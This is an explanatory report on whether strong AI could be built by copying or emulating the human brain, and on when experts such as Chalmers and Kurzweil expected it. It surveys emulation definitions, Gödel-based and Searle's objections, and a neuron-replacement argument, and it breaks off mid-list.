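# Can strong AI be built by copying what produces human intelligence, and when do experts expect it?

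## What is being asked, and the two ways of copying a brain

Strong AI is artificial intelligence with the general intelligence of a human being. It could learn a new trade, follow an argument or plan a journey, as well as play chess or label photographs. The existence argument starts from the fact that people have general intelligence. Their brains produce it, and brains are physical objects, so many people infer that an artificial object could produce it too.

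People who accept it often also claim that engineers can build strong AI by copying the brain, and that they will do so soon, with one popular estimate being the 2030s. Those claims need their own evidence. "Copying the brain" is also vague, because it can mean either using the brain's principles to design a different machine or reproducing the brain itself. These projects are as different as designing an aeroplane and duplicating a pigeon.

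### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle gave "strong AI" its older meaning in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because they let researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI was the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind, which Searle argued against with his Chinese room thought experiment. In his sense, strong AI is therefore a thesis rather than something that could be built.

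Later writers used "strong AI" to mean the machine itself. Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), which reports the views of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, uses "strong" AI to mean machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. A machine might do every intellectual job that people do without having a mind. Strong AI would then exist in Kurzweil's sense, even though the thesis that Searle attacked would be false. This report uses the later meaning unless it mentions Searle by name. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a near-synonym, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though forecasters define it differently.

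### Brains and their sizes

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals and passes them on, often as brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them at one moment. Neurons and synapses change as an animal learns, and the connectome does not contain the rules for those changes (the update rules). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does per second.

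The sizes below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025).

| | Neurons | Synapses | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ |
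| Human | about 86 billion | no agreed count | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

If the mouse density held throughout the brain, it would give a little over 200 billion synapses. The human row is the least certain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argued that nobody can properly justify the usual figure of 86 billion neurons, and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. Nobody counts human synapses one by one either. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the average number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse belongs to two neurons. With 86 billion neurons and ten thousand synapses per neuron, a common round number, that gives about 430 trillion synapses.

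Even on the low estimate, a human brain has more than 400,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Successfully copying a fly's brain would therefore be good evidence that the method works, but a rather poor guide to the resources needed to copy a human's.

### A wing, birds in general, and one pigeon

Someone who wants to build something that flies can learn from birds in several ways. She can work out how a wing's shape produces lift as it moves through air, and build an aeroplane. She can copy the anatomy of birds, with feathers, hollow bones and flight muscles, and build an artificial bird that flaps and perches but isn't a copy of any particular bird. Or she can copy one particular pigeon, including whatever in its brain lets it find its way home.

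The aeroplane corresponds to functional copying, which means building a system with the brain's general structures or learning methods but without any individual's wiring or memories. The artificial bird and the copied pigeon correspond to brain emulation, which is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. A generic emulation works like a human brain but doesn't copy any particular person's. A person-preserving emulation is accurate enough to keep one individual's memories and character.

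Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set separate tests for these two kinds of emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. A "species generic" emulation has to show the full range of behaviour typical of the species and its full capacity to learn. An "individual" emulation has to resemble the original brain more than any other brain and retain most of its memories and skills. If the original was an animal, someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation. They listed whether the emulation would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original, as further criteria but mostly set them aside.

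Strong AI needs only a generic copy of a brain. Even that is not easy to obtain, because every brain that a laboratory can put under a microscope came from a particular animal. One way around this is to combine several animals' brains. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the full version of the survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), the first worm connectome, from 1986, was assembled from sections of five different animals, so it does not map the brain of any single worm.

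Functional copying and emulation also require different knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that someone emulating a brain needs a complete database of low-level detail and the local rules that carry the brain from one moment to the next, but very little understanding of why a piece of cortex is arranged as it is. Functional copying requires that kind of understanding and little of the detail. Similarly, someone could reproduce a pigeon feather by feather without knowing any aerodynamics, while an aircraft designer needs aerodynamics but no knowledge of feathers. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation would still take some understanding, both to decide which data matter and to check whether the finished model behaves properly.

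### Matching outputs and matching causes

Emulation is a computing term: an emulator for an old computer reproduces the processor, the memory and the way they handle stored information, so that old programs run on new hardware. It leaves out the electrical behaviour of the original chips, which doesn't affect the programs. In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation mimics only the outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them.

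They offer a strict version. Take a system with an internal state x(t) at time t, inputs I and outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Here f is the rule that updates the state and g is the rule that turns the state into visible output. A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Relabelling is allowed because a model can store a voltage as a number in memory without changing the causal pattern.

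Taken literally, this standard would rule out copying brains. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system a tiny difference at the start grows until the model no longer matches the original. They suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copied pigeon may then choose a different branch than the original would have, as long as the original might have chosen it too.

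Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a large language model (a program that learns to continue text) trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, and may be convincing on anything the diary covers. But a diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that the model, if asked about a childhood memory the writer never wrote down, would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, an animated film of the pigeon could reproduce every recorded flight but could not show how the bird would fly in a new wind.

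Strong AI is defined by what a machine can do, so a system that handled new situations as well as people do would qualify whether or not it emulated a brain. Similarly, an aeroplane flies without emulating a bird. Matching the causes of human behaviour matters most to people who want to bring back a particular person, or who hope to reproduce human abilities without first understanding them.

The word "emulation" is also easy to claim too early, and Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum conditions for it. The model must:

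- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome down to the synapses;
- include different types of cell;
- represent each neuron at least as a "point neuron", a single unit without internal shape;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

A model that passes is only a candidate, because how faithfully it predicts the real brain is a separate question. What counts as a "whole brain" is also partly a convention. The full report sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons, while the web edition sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume.

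### What counts as a copy

Both definitions of emulation contain the phrase "at a chosen level", and the choice of level matters a good deal. The standard account of levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who explained it using a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982).

At the top level is the task: what the machine computes, and why. A cash register adds. It adds, and does not multiply, because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles cost the same paid for together or apart, and a refund cancels a purchase. Those conditions define addition. Below the task is the algorithm, together with the way the machine represents its numbers. The register might use ordinary decimal digits, start from the right and carry when a column exceeds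 nine, or it might work in binary. At the bottom are the physical parts, which could be gears or transistors. (The number of levels is not sacred. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four, with an extra one for mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware.)

Whether one thing copies another depends on the level at which they are compared. A child adding up a bill on paper copies a cash register at the level of the task. If she carries digits in the same way, she also copies its algorithm, but she is physically nothing like it.

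Functional copying takes the task from the brain, and perhaps some of the algorithms, and lets engineers choose the parts. If it takes only the task, it is hardly copying, since a machine that solves the same problems as a brain may owe nothing to biology. Emulation copies the parts, on the assumption that the algorithm and the task will come with them. Marr thought this was a bad way to *understand* anything, and compared studying perception only through neurons to studying bird flight only through feathers. He made a similar criticism of his own 1969 theory that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a memory device for learning movements. Even if the theory was right, he later wrote, it did not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. This is a serious warning for functional copying, but it matters less for emulation, which aims to produce a working brain rather than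 to explain one.

Whole brain emulation could be attempted at different levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven, from high-level modules to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most estimates of the level required fell between the fourth, networks of spiking neurons, and the sixth, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Emulation presupposes what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level the finer detail below stops affecting what happens above, much as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. Their example of a system without scale separation is turbulent fluid, where predicting large-scale behaviour requires simulating the small scale too. Aeroplanes still fly through turbulent air, so a lack of scale separation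 in brains would rule out emulation but not strong AI.

### Possible, feasible, and when

Whether strong AI is possible in principle, whether a given route to it is feasible, and when it will arrive are separate questions. Birds, for example, were always proof that things heavier than air can fly, but nobody could have used that proof to predict that the Wright brothers would fly in 1903. Earlier inventors' failures with flapping wings were evidence against that method, but they did not prove flight impossible.

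The physical Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time, can compute anything that a physical process can compute. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that if the brain's activity is a computation of this kind, a computer could in principle carry it out. They add that this does not show the computation is feasible. In practice, both computer memory and the money to pay for it are limited.

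The difference between whether human-level AI is possible and when it will arrive is easier to miss. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it "before long", and that an emulation would amount to human-level AI. He concluded that such AI will exist before long, unless something like a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. He defined "before long" as within centuries, though a hurried reader may assume he meant a decade or two. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

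Chalmers' argument does not depend on his being right about 2040. Part of his support for the emulation premise is that a computer can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, which is a claim about what is possible, not about when it will happen. Others who thought human-level machines possible predicted quite different dates. Chalmers reports that in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected a machine far beyond human intelligence by 2000, and that in 2005 Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Kurzweil's other date, the 2020 that Forbes reported, was only for affordable hardware, and he said the controversy had moved on to the algorithms.

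The mistaken version of the argument starts from the premises that the brain is a machine and that people can copy machines, and concludes that human-level AI will arrive in the 2030s, though neither premise is about timing.

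## The argument that the brain is a physical system and so can be reproduced

People often put the existence argument as a single step: human brains are intelligent, so a machine could be too. Chalmers supplies the missing steps in what he calls the emulation argument, which has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate that machine.
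3. If they do emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is strong AI. By "emulate" he means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

### What supports the premises

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. It doesn't have to be made of metal or designed by anyone. Biology and physics suggest that every organ, including the heart and the kidney, is a machine, and Chalmers sees no reason to make an exception for the brain.

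He supports the premise about capacity with a theoretical argument and a historical one. The theoretical argument is that a computer can emulate any machine, including a brain, if it can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes and if simulating a machine's smallest processes closely enough is a way of emulating the machine. The historical argument is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he sees no sign of a limit. The theoretical argument shows at most that emulation is possible in principle, since a human brain has roughly 10²⁶ atoms and nobody proposes to track them one at a time. Only the historical argument, which is much looser, bears on whether people will ever emulate a brain.

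The premise that an emulated brain would be AI is nearly true by definition. An emulation of a human brain behaves roughly as a human does, and Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, including what a system would do in situations that never arise. He chose this measure partly to set aside the objection, from Searle and the philosopher Ned Block, that such a system might have no mind. Although simulations don't usually do what the original does, they can when the original's product is information. A simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums, for example, even though a simulated pendulum can't knock a glass off a table. Plans, proofs and answers are information too, and a robot body could turn them into movement.

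Chalmers defines "defeaters" as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacities to create intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as people losing interest or deciding that such machines are a bad idea and banning them. The argument makes an exception for defeaters because its premises concern what people will be *able* to do, while its conclusion concerns what will happen.

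Chalmers limits what counts as a "defeater" so that his conclusion isn't trivial. If the term covered everything that could prevent AI, he would have proved only that there will be AI unless something prevents it. So if brains turned out to be impossible to emulate, that would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater.

Chalmers admits that the line is blurry for resources, since a shortage of computers might stop people from using a capacity or might mean that they never had it. This makes the argument a weaker guide to what to expect. If emulating one brain cost more than the whole world earns in a year, a defender could call the expense a defeater and keep the argument intact, but it would no longer give much reason to expect strong AI. Wars and extinction raise a similar problem. Prinz (2013) considered it a serious problem that human life may end long before machines far surpass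 us, while Chalmers accepts a conclusion that holds only if nothing of the kind happens.

### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

The most famous argument against the idea that people are machines comes from mathematical logic. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that no machine can do everything a human mind can.

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions with rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system S that can handle simple arithmetic, a sentence G that in effect means "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove that G is provable in S, which contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. Since S is consistent, it cannot prove G. This is what G means, so G is true.

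Lucas applied this to machines as follows. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite number of kinds of operation and a definite set of built-in assumptions. In principle, someone could write out everything it does as a proof in some formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can never produce as true. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that, for any machine, a person can do something the machine can't.

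Giving the machine the missing sentence as an extra assumption doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged machine corresponds to a new formal system with a new Gödel sentence. Building in a rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't solve it either, since the machine with that rule has a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name a particular machine and he then finds its Gödel sentence.

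The problem is the step where the person "sees" that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* S is consistent, G is true. To assert G outright, a person must also know that S is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose that Ann is in fact a machine running S. Both she and S can prove that G is true if S is consistent, and neither can prove that S is consistent, so nothing in this argument distinguishes Ann from the machine.

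Lucas knew this objection and credited versions of it to the logician Hartley Rogers and the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He answered that a mind can argue informally for its own consistency, and must assume it to think at all. He granted that people contradict themselves, but said that they give up one of the claims when they notice, whereas an inconsistent formal system would prove everything. These are reasonable remarks about how people behave, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that having to assume one is consistent is different from being consistent.

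The encyclopedia also describes several other replies to Lucas. Paul Benacerraf argued that the formal system describing a human being might be too complicated for any human to write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that colleagues and computers could help. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which Lucas can't assert without contradicting himself, though everyone else can see that it is true. So people seem to have the same sort of limitation that Lucas found in machines.

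Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski (2020) likewise holds in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that the mind is more than a machine.

Even if Lucas were right, strong AI would still be possible. He accepted that engineers could build a machine to match any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could match every piece. The machine would be unable to assert one peculiar sentence about itself, which would not stop it from learning a trade or planning a journey. At the end of his paper he also allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction of valves and relays might become unpredictable, answer the Gödel question correctly and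 begin to have a mind of its own. He would then refuse to call it a machine, since nobody could work out its behaviour from its parts, but that objection is about the word "machine" and would matter little to an engineer who had built one.

### Penrose and uncomputable physics

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found two separate arguments in the later book and thought the neglected one was more interesting. It goes roughly like this. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. Let F′ be F plus the assumption that I am F. F′ is also sound, so I know its Gödel sentence is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, and by assumption my reasoning can do no more than F′. I would then both know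 the sentence is true and be unable to know it, so no such F can exist.

This version doesn't require inspecting a particular machine's rules. According to Chalmers, its weak point is the claim that I know my own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians are sometimes wrong about theirs. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake until 1890. Penrose replied that errors mathematicians can correct don't count, and that only what they hold to be "unassailably" true matters. McDermott found that word too vague to support the argument, which seems right, since Kempe's proof probably looked unassailable before the mistake was found.

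Penrose then argued that if no computation can reproduce human thought, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce. He looked for it in quantum effects inside microtubules, tiny protein tubes in cells. Others doubt that quantum effects could influence neurons in this way. Stanley Klein, for example, objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for such effects to be easy to find.

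Chalmers' 2010 reply doesn't depend on who is right about microtubules, because his argument doesn't require the artificial system to be a classical computer, or even a computer at all. Penrose still thinks that the brain is a physical mechanism. If its intelligence comes from an unusual quantum process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same process. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995) summarized Penrose's position as the view that nobody can build artificial minds without new physics. On that reading, Penrose's position implies that strong AI would take much longer and need different hardware, but he has not shown that it is impossible.

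The logician Selmer Bringsjord made a related argument, that humans are more powerful than Turing machines and that an ordinary computer can never create such a system. In his 2012 response to commentators, Chalmers saw little reason to think humans have this extra power. But if they do, he argued, some natural process must produce it, and there is no obvious reason why an artificial system couldn't use that process too.

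This reply allows for strong AI, but not for brain emulation in the ordinary sense of a program running on a computer. It also removes the theoretical support for the premise about capacity, because if some physical processes are uncomputable, a computer cannot simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy. Someone who agrees with Penrose can still think strong AI is possible, but must expect it to come from a kind of device that nobody yet knows how to design.

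### Dreyfus, rules and bodies

Chalmers cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as arguing, in 1972, that no computational machine could ever emulate human cognition. As Chalmers reads him, Dreyfus denies that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. A program for diagnosing illness might work that way, using rules such as "if there is a fever and a rash, consider measles". Dreyfus allows that the brain may be a different sort of mechanical system, made up of "subsymbolic" processes. In a connectionist network, for instance, many simple units pass numbers to one another, and no single unit has to stand for a fever, a rash or a rule about measles.

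Chalmers answers that engineers can build subsymbolic systems too. He concedes much less here than in his reply to Penrose, because an ordinary computer can run a connectionist network. The computer follows exact rules for updating each unit, but those rules aren't about measles. In Marr's terms, they belong to a lower level than the one Dreyfus attacked. Dreyfus's objection therefore applies to one way of writing intelligent programs, and Chalmers himself doubted that programming an AI directly would succeed.

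Some critics think it is a mistake to look at the brain alone. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), which opens a journal symposium on Chalmers' paper, reports that Francis Heylighen regards the brain as inseparable from its immediate environment. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, also in the symposium, argues that the brain is not computational. Chalmers replied to the point about bodies and culture by suggesting that engineers could put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain, though he conceded that such a simulation might take more resources. Heylighen's point is thus a good reason to raise estimates of the resources an emulation would need, and to suspect that an isolated brain model might do nothing intelligent, but it doesn't show that the project is impossible.

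### Dualism

Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus all leave room for some kind of artificial mind, but one form of dualism may not. Dualists hold that some aspects of the mind, such as consciousness, are not physical. René Descartes' version adds that the nonphysical mind acts on the brain and so affects what people do. If that is true, a perfect copy of the brain's physical workings would lack one of the causes of human behaviour and might not behave intelligently.

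To block the argument, a dualist needs something nonphysical that both helps to produce intelligent behaviour and cannot be emulated or created artificially. If consciousness is nonphysical but makes no difference to behaviour, the copy would still act just as a person does, which is enough for AI in Chalmers' behavioural sense. If consciousness affects behaviour in a regular way, a model could include its effects, much as an engineer can model a component from the way it responds without knowing what is inside.

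Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he thinks there is little evidence for the strong form that the objection requires, and that the evidence so far suggests the brain is mechanical. He still leaves the objection open as a possibility because so much about the brain and consciousness is unknown. That seems about right, since the premise that the brain is a machine is a well-supported empirical claim that could still turn out to be false.

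### The double pendulum

Another objection is that even if the brain is physical, its existence doesn't prove that a computer running some software could reproduce it. Computers can't perfectly simulate even a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), so on this view there is no reason to expect them to reproduce a brain. Awret reports a similar doubt from the philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky, who denies that computers can simulate the smallest physical processes arbitrarily closely.

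The example is a good one, because a double pendulum is so simple. Four numbers describe its state at any moment: the angles of the two arms and the speeds at which they are turning. The laws of its motion are well known. But if someone swings it hard, the motion is chaotic, and a small error in the starting numbers grows exponentially. Suppose for illustration that the error grows tenfold every second:

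error after t seconds = starting error × 10ᵗ

If a model's starting angle is wrong by a millionth of a degree, its prediction will be wrong by one degree after six seconds. After eight seconds the error is about a hundred degrees, which makes the prediction useless. Measuring the starting angle a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only three seconds. Predicting a full hour of swinging would take about 3,600 extra decimal places, which is more than any instrument could ever measure.

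So the objection is correct about predicting the path of one particular pendulum. But after those eight seconds, the model still behaves like a double pendulum. It keeps swinging, follows the same laws, and never rises higher than its energy allows. If the friction is right, it slows down and stops in about the right time. Over many runs, its lower arm flips over the top about as often as a real one's does. Someone shown drawings of the model's motion and a real pendulum's couldn't tell which was which. Two real pendulums from the same workshop, released by hand from the same position, would also soon move differently, so even a real double pendulum would fail a test that required exact agreement.

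Strong AI needs only a model that behaves as a real brain might. If an emulated engineer solves a problem by a different method than the original engineer would have used, the problem is still solved. Chalmers asks for just approximate patterns of behaviour, and Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard allows such differences because it tolerates errors smaller than the brain's own noise. Even an emulation meant to preserve a particular person only has to say things that person might have said. The accuracy that chaos rules out matters only for forecasting an individual's exact words and movements.

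The pendulum model, however, behaves like a real pendulum because it has the right laws. If its designer forgets friction, it will swing for ever, and tolerating small errors won't fix that. Physicists know the laws of a pendulum, but the brain's update rules are still largely unknown, and a mistake in those could produce a model that has seizures or never learns anything. It is also conceivable that intelligence depends on physical detail so fine that any computer would round it off. That would be a serious objection, but chaos alone isn't enough evidence for it. People stay intelligent through fevers, cups of coffee and the steady loss of brain cells, which gives some reason to doubt that intelligence depends on such fine detail.

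### What existence leaves unproved

The objection is still partly right, because the existence of something shows only that there is at least one way for it to come about. The sun proves that nuclear fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years, but it does so because its own enormous weight holds it together, which no power station can imitate. A fusion reactor needs a different method, and the sun's existence doesn't guarantee that one will work.

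Every known human-level intelligence grew from an embryo and then learned for years in a body among other people. Their existence doesn't guarantee that scientists could grow a working brain in a vat, and software is a much bigger departure from how these intelligences developed. The argument from the brain's existence therefore needs a further premise, that an artificial system can share whatever makes a brain intelligent.

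Chalmers' argument includes the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain. He supports this with claims about physics and the progress of science, but human intelligence could exist even if those claims were false. He also argues separately from the fact that evolution produced intelligence. The physics supports fairly well the view that strong AI is possible in principle, since nobody has identified anything in the brain that an artificial system could not reproduce. Whether emulation is a feasible way to build it depends on how far brain scanning and modelling can advance.

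### "Before long"

By "before long", Chalmers means within centuries, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within the next three decades. He thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, so extrapolating from faster hardware was a poor guide. Kurzweil's estimate of 2030 relied on brain emulation, and Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists considered such estimates too optimistic.

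He explained the choice of centuries more fully in 2012, when answering Plotnitsky's suggestion that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. He was a little sceptical of Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that emulation might be possible within decades. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 researchers could simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity (the way they change with learning) very well. He allowed another century for any remaining structure inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings, which comes to roughly 2300. He described these as seat-of-the-pants estimates, not science, and meant them to be conservative.

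The argument would be just as valid if "before long" were replaced with "within ten thousand years" or "by 2035". Only the premise about capacity would become easier or harder to believe. A general record of scientific progress helps very little in choosing between those dates. Even a reliable date for brain emulation would only be a latest date for strong AI, absent defeaters, because someone might build it sooner by another method, such as machine learning or artificial evolution, both of which Chalmers considered serious possibilities.

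## Whether a working copy would have a mind

The emulation argument's last premise, that an emulated brain would be intelligent, is easy to accept because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. But people usually also want to know whether a mind has understanding and consciousness. Understanding means knowing what words are about. A tourist reading aloud from a phrasebook can order soup in Hungarian without understanding what she is saying. She is still conscious of the soup, because there is something it is like for her to taste it. An emulated brain might order soup and discuss it at length while lacking understanding, consciousness or both.

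### A machine with every answer written in advance

Alan Turing proposed a behavioural test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block pointed out that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a better definition without a judge, under which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. He then described a machine that can do this but is plainly not intelligent.

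People can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every such conversation in which one side's remarks make sense, all written out in advance by a large team. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, it finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence. Nobody could tell from the conversation that it was a machine, but it only looks up replies. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it made would have been thought up by a programmer.

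Nobody could build this machine. If the person chose from only a thousand sentences at each of thirty turns, the team would need to prepare for 10⁹⁰ conversations, vastly more than the number of atoms in a brain. The machine still counts against the definition, because a counterexample to a definition only has to be conceivable. But since it can't be built, behavioural tests are better evidence than Block's example might suggest. A real machine that talks sensibly about whatever comes up can't be looking up whole conversations, so it must use some method that needs far less storage. A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, goes further and argues that his machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, whatever the processes inside it.

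Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, though he did not require the method to be human. He thought it would be chauvinism to call friendly Martians unintelligent if they turned out to process information quite differently from people. His machine is a problem for anyone who copies only a brain's outputs, but not much of one for emulation, which copies the processes that produce them.

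### The Chinese room

Searle's objection is more threatening, because he denied that even the right internal program would be enough for a mind. His target was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same sort of answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Some enthusiasts claimed that it literally understood the stories.

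In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese:

1. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, which is the background information about restaurants.
2. They give him a second batch, the story, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
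3. They give him a third batch, the questions, with rules for which symbols to hand back.
4. With practice, and with improvements to the rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

Nobody tells the man in the room that the batches of Chinese symbols are a story and questions, or that the symbols he sends back are answers. He also answers questions about English stories, and does so equally well, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. Yet in Chinese he has done everything that the computer does. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, since a person could follow any program by hand without knowing what the symbols meant.

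The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside him understands, which isn't obvious. A modern computer's operating system can't open an old console's games, but an emulated console running as a process on that computer can. Perhaps the man is likewise running a Chinese speaker whose knowledge he can't access. Searle considered a version of this idea and replied that the Chinese part of the man knows only that one squiggle follows another, while the English part knows that the stories are about hamburgers. But the two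 sides disagree about whether the Chinese part knows more than that, so his reply begs the question. He accused the systems reply of the same fault, with some justice, because good answers alone don't prove that the system understands.

Others suggested putting the computer in a robot, with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs. Searle replied that even if some of the symbols he receives came from a camera, and some that he hands back moved a leg, he wouldn't know it and would still just be matching shapes.

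### Simulating the brain of a Chinese speaker

One reply to Searle describes something close to brain emulation. Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain as she listens to a story and answers questions about it. If she understands the story, it seems odd to deny that the simulation does too.

Searle answered with a version of the room in which the man operates a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When symbols arrive, he looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" the answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies only the pattern of the firings and leaves out the causal powers by which real neurons produce understanding. Sandberg and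 Bostrom's definition of emulation requires only the pattern, which Searle considered the wrong thing to copy.

If the pipes had one valve for each of 430 trillion synapses, the man, turning one valve every second, would need about 14 million years to adjust each valve once. People have no experience of a system like this, so their feeling that it couldn't understand Chinese is weak evidence. Searle also never identified the causal powers that matter. He compared the question to whether some chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, and left it to future science.

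*The modern phlogiston*, an article in The Conversation by an engineer who works on artificial brain tissue, similarly argues that a computer model of thinking need not think, just as someone who flies from Melbourne to London in a flight simulator is still in Melbourne. The engineer would rather build inorganic tissue that uses the brain's own physics, including its electromagnetic fields. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, responds to this kind of argument by saying that although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how a thing's parts affect one another. The flight simulator example doesn't show whether a mind is more like a rainstorm or a computer in this respect.

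### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists hold that minds resemble computers in this respect. On their view, mental states depend on a system's causal organization and not on its material. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies an organization by listing the parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. He argues that any two systems with the same organization, in enough detail to fix how they would behave, have the same conscious experiences. His main argument assumes the opposite and tries to show that this leads somewhere incredible:

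1. Suppose that Robot has silicon chips organized exactly as Dave's neurons are, and that Robot has no experiences.
2. Surgeons replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters turn chemical and electrical signals into digital ones and back, so the rest of his brain receives the same signals as before.
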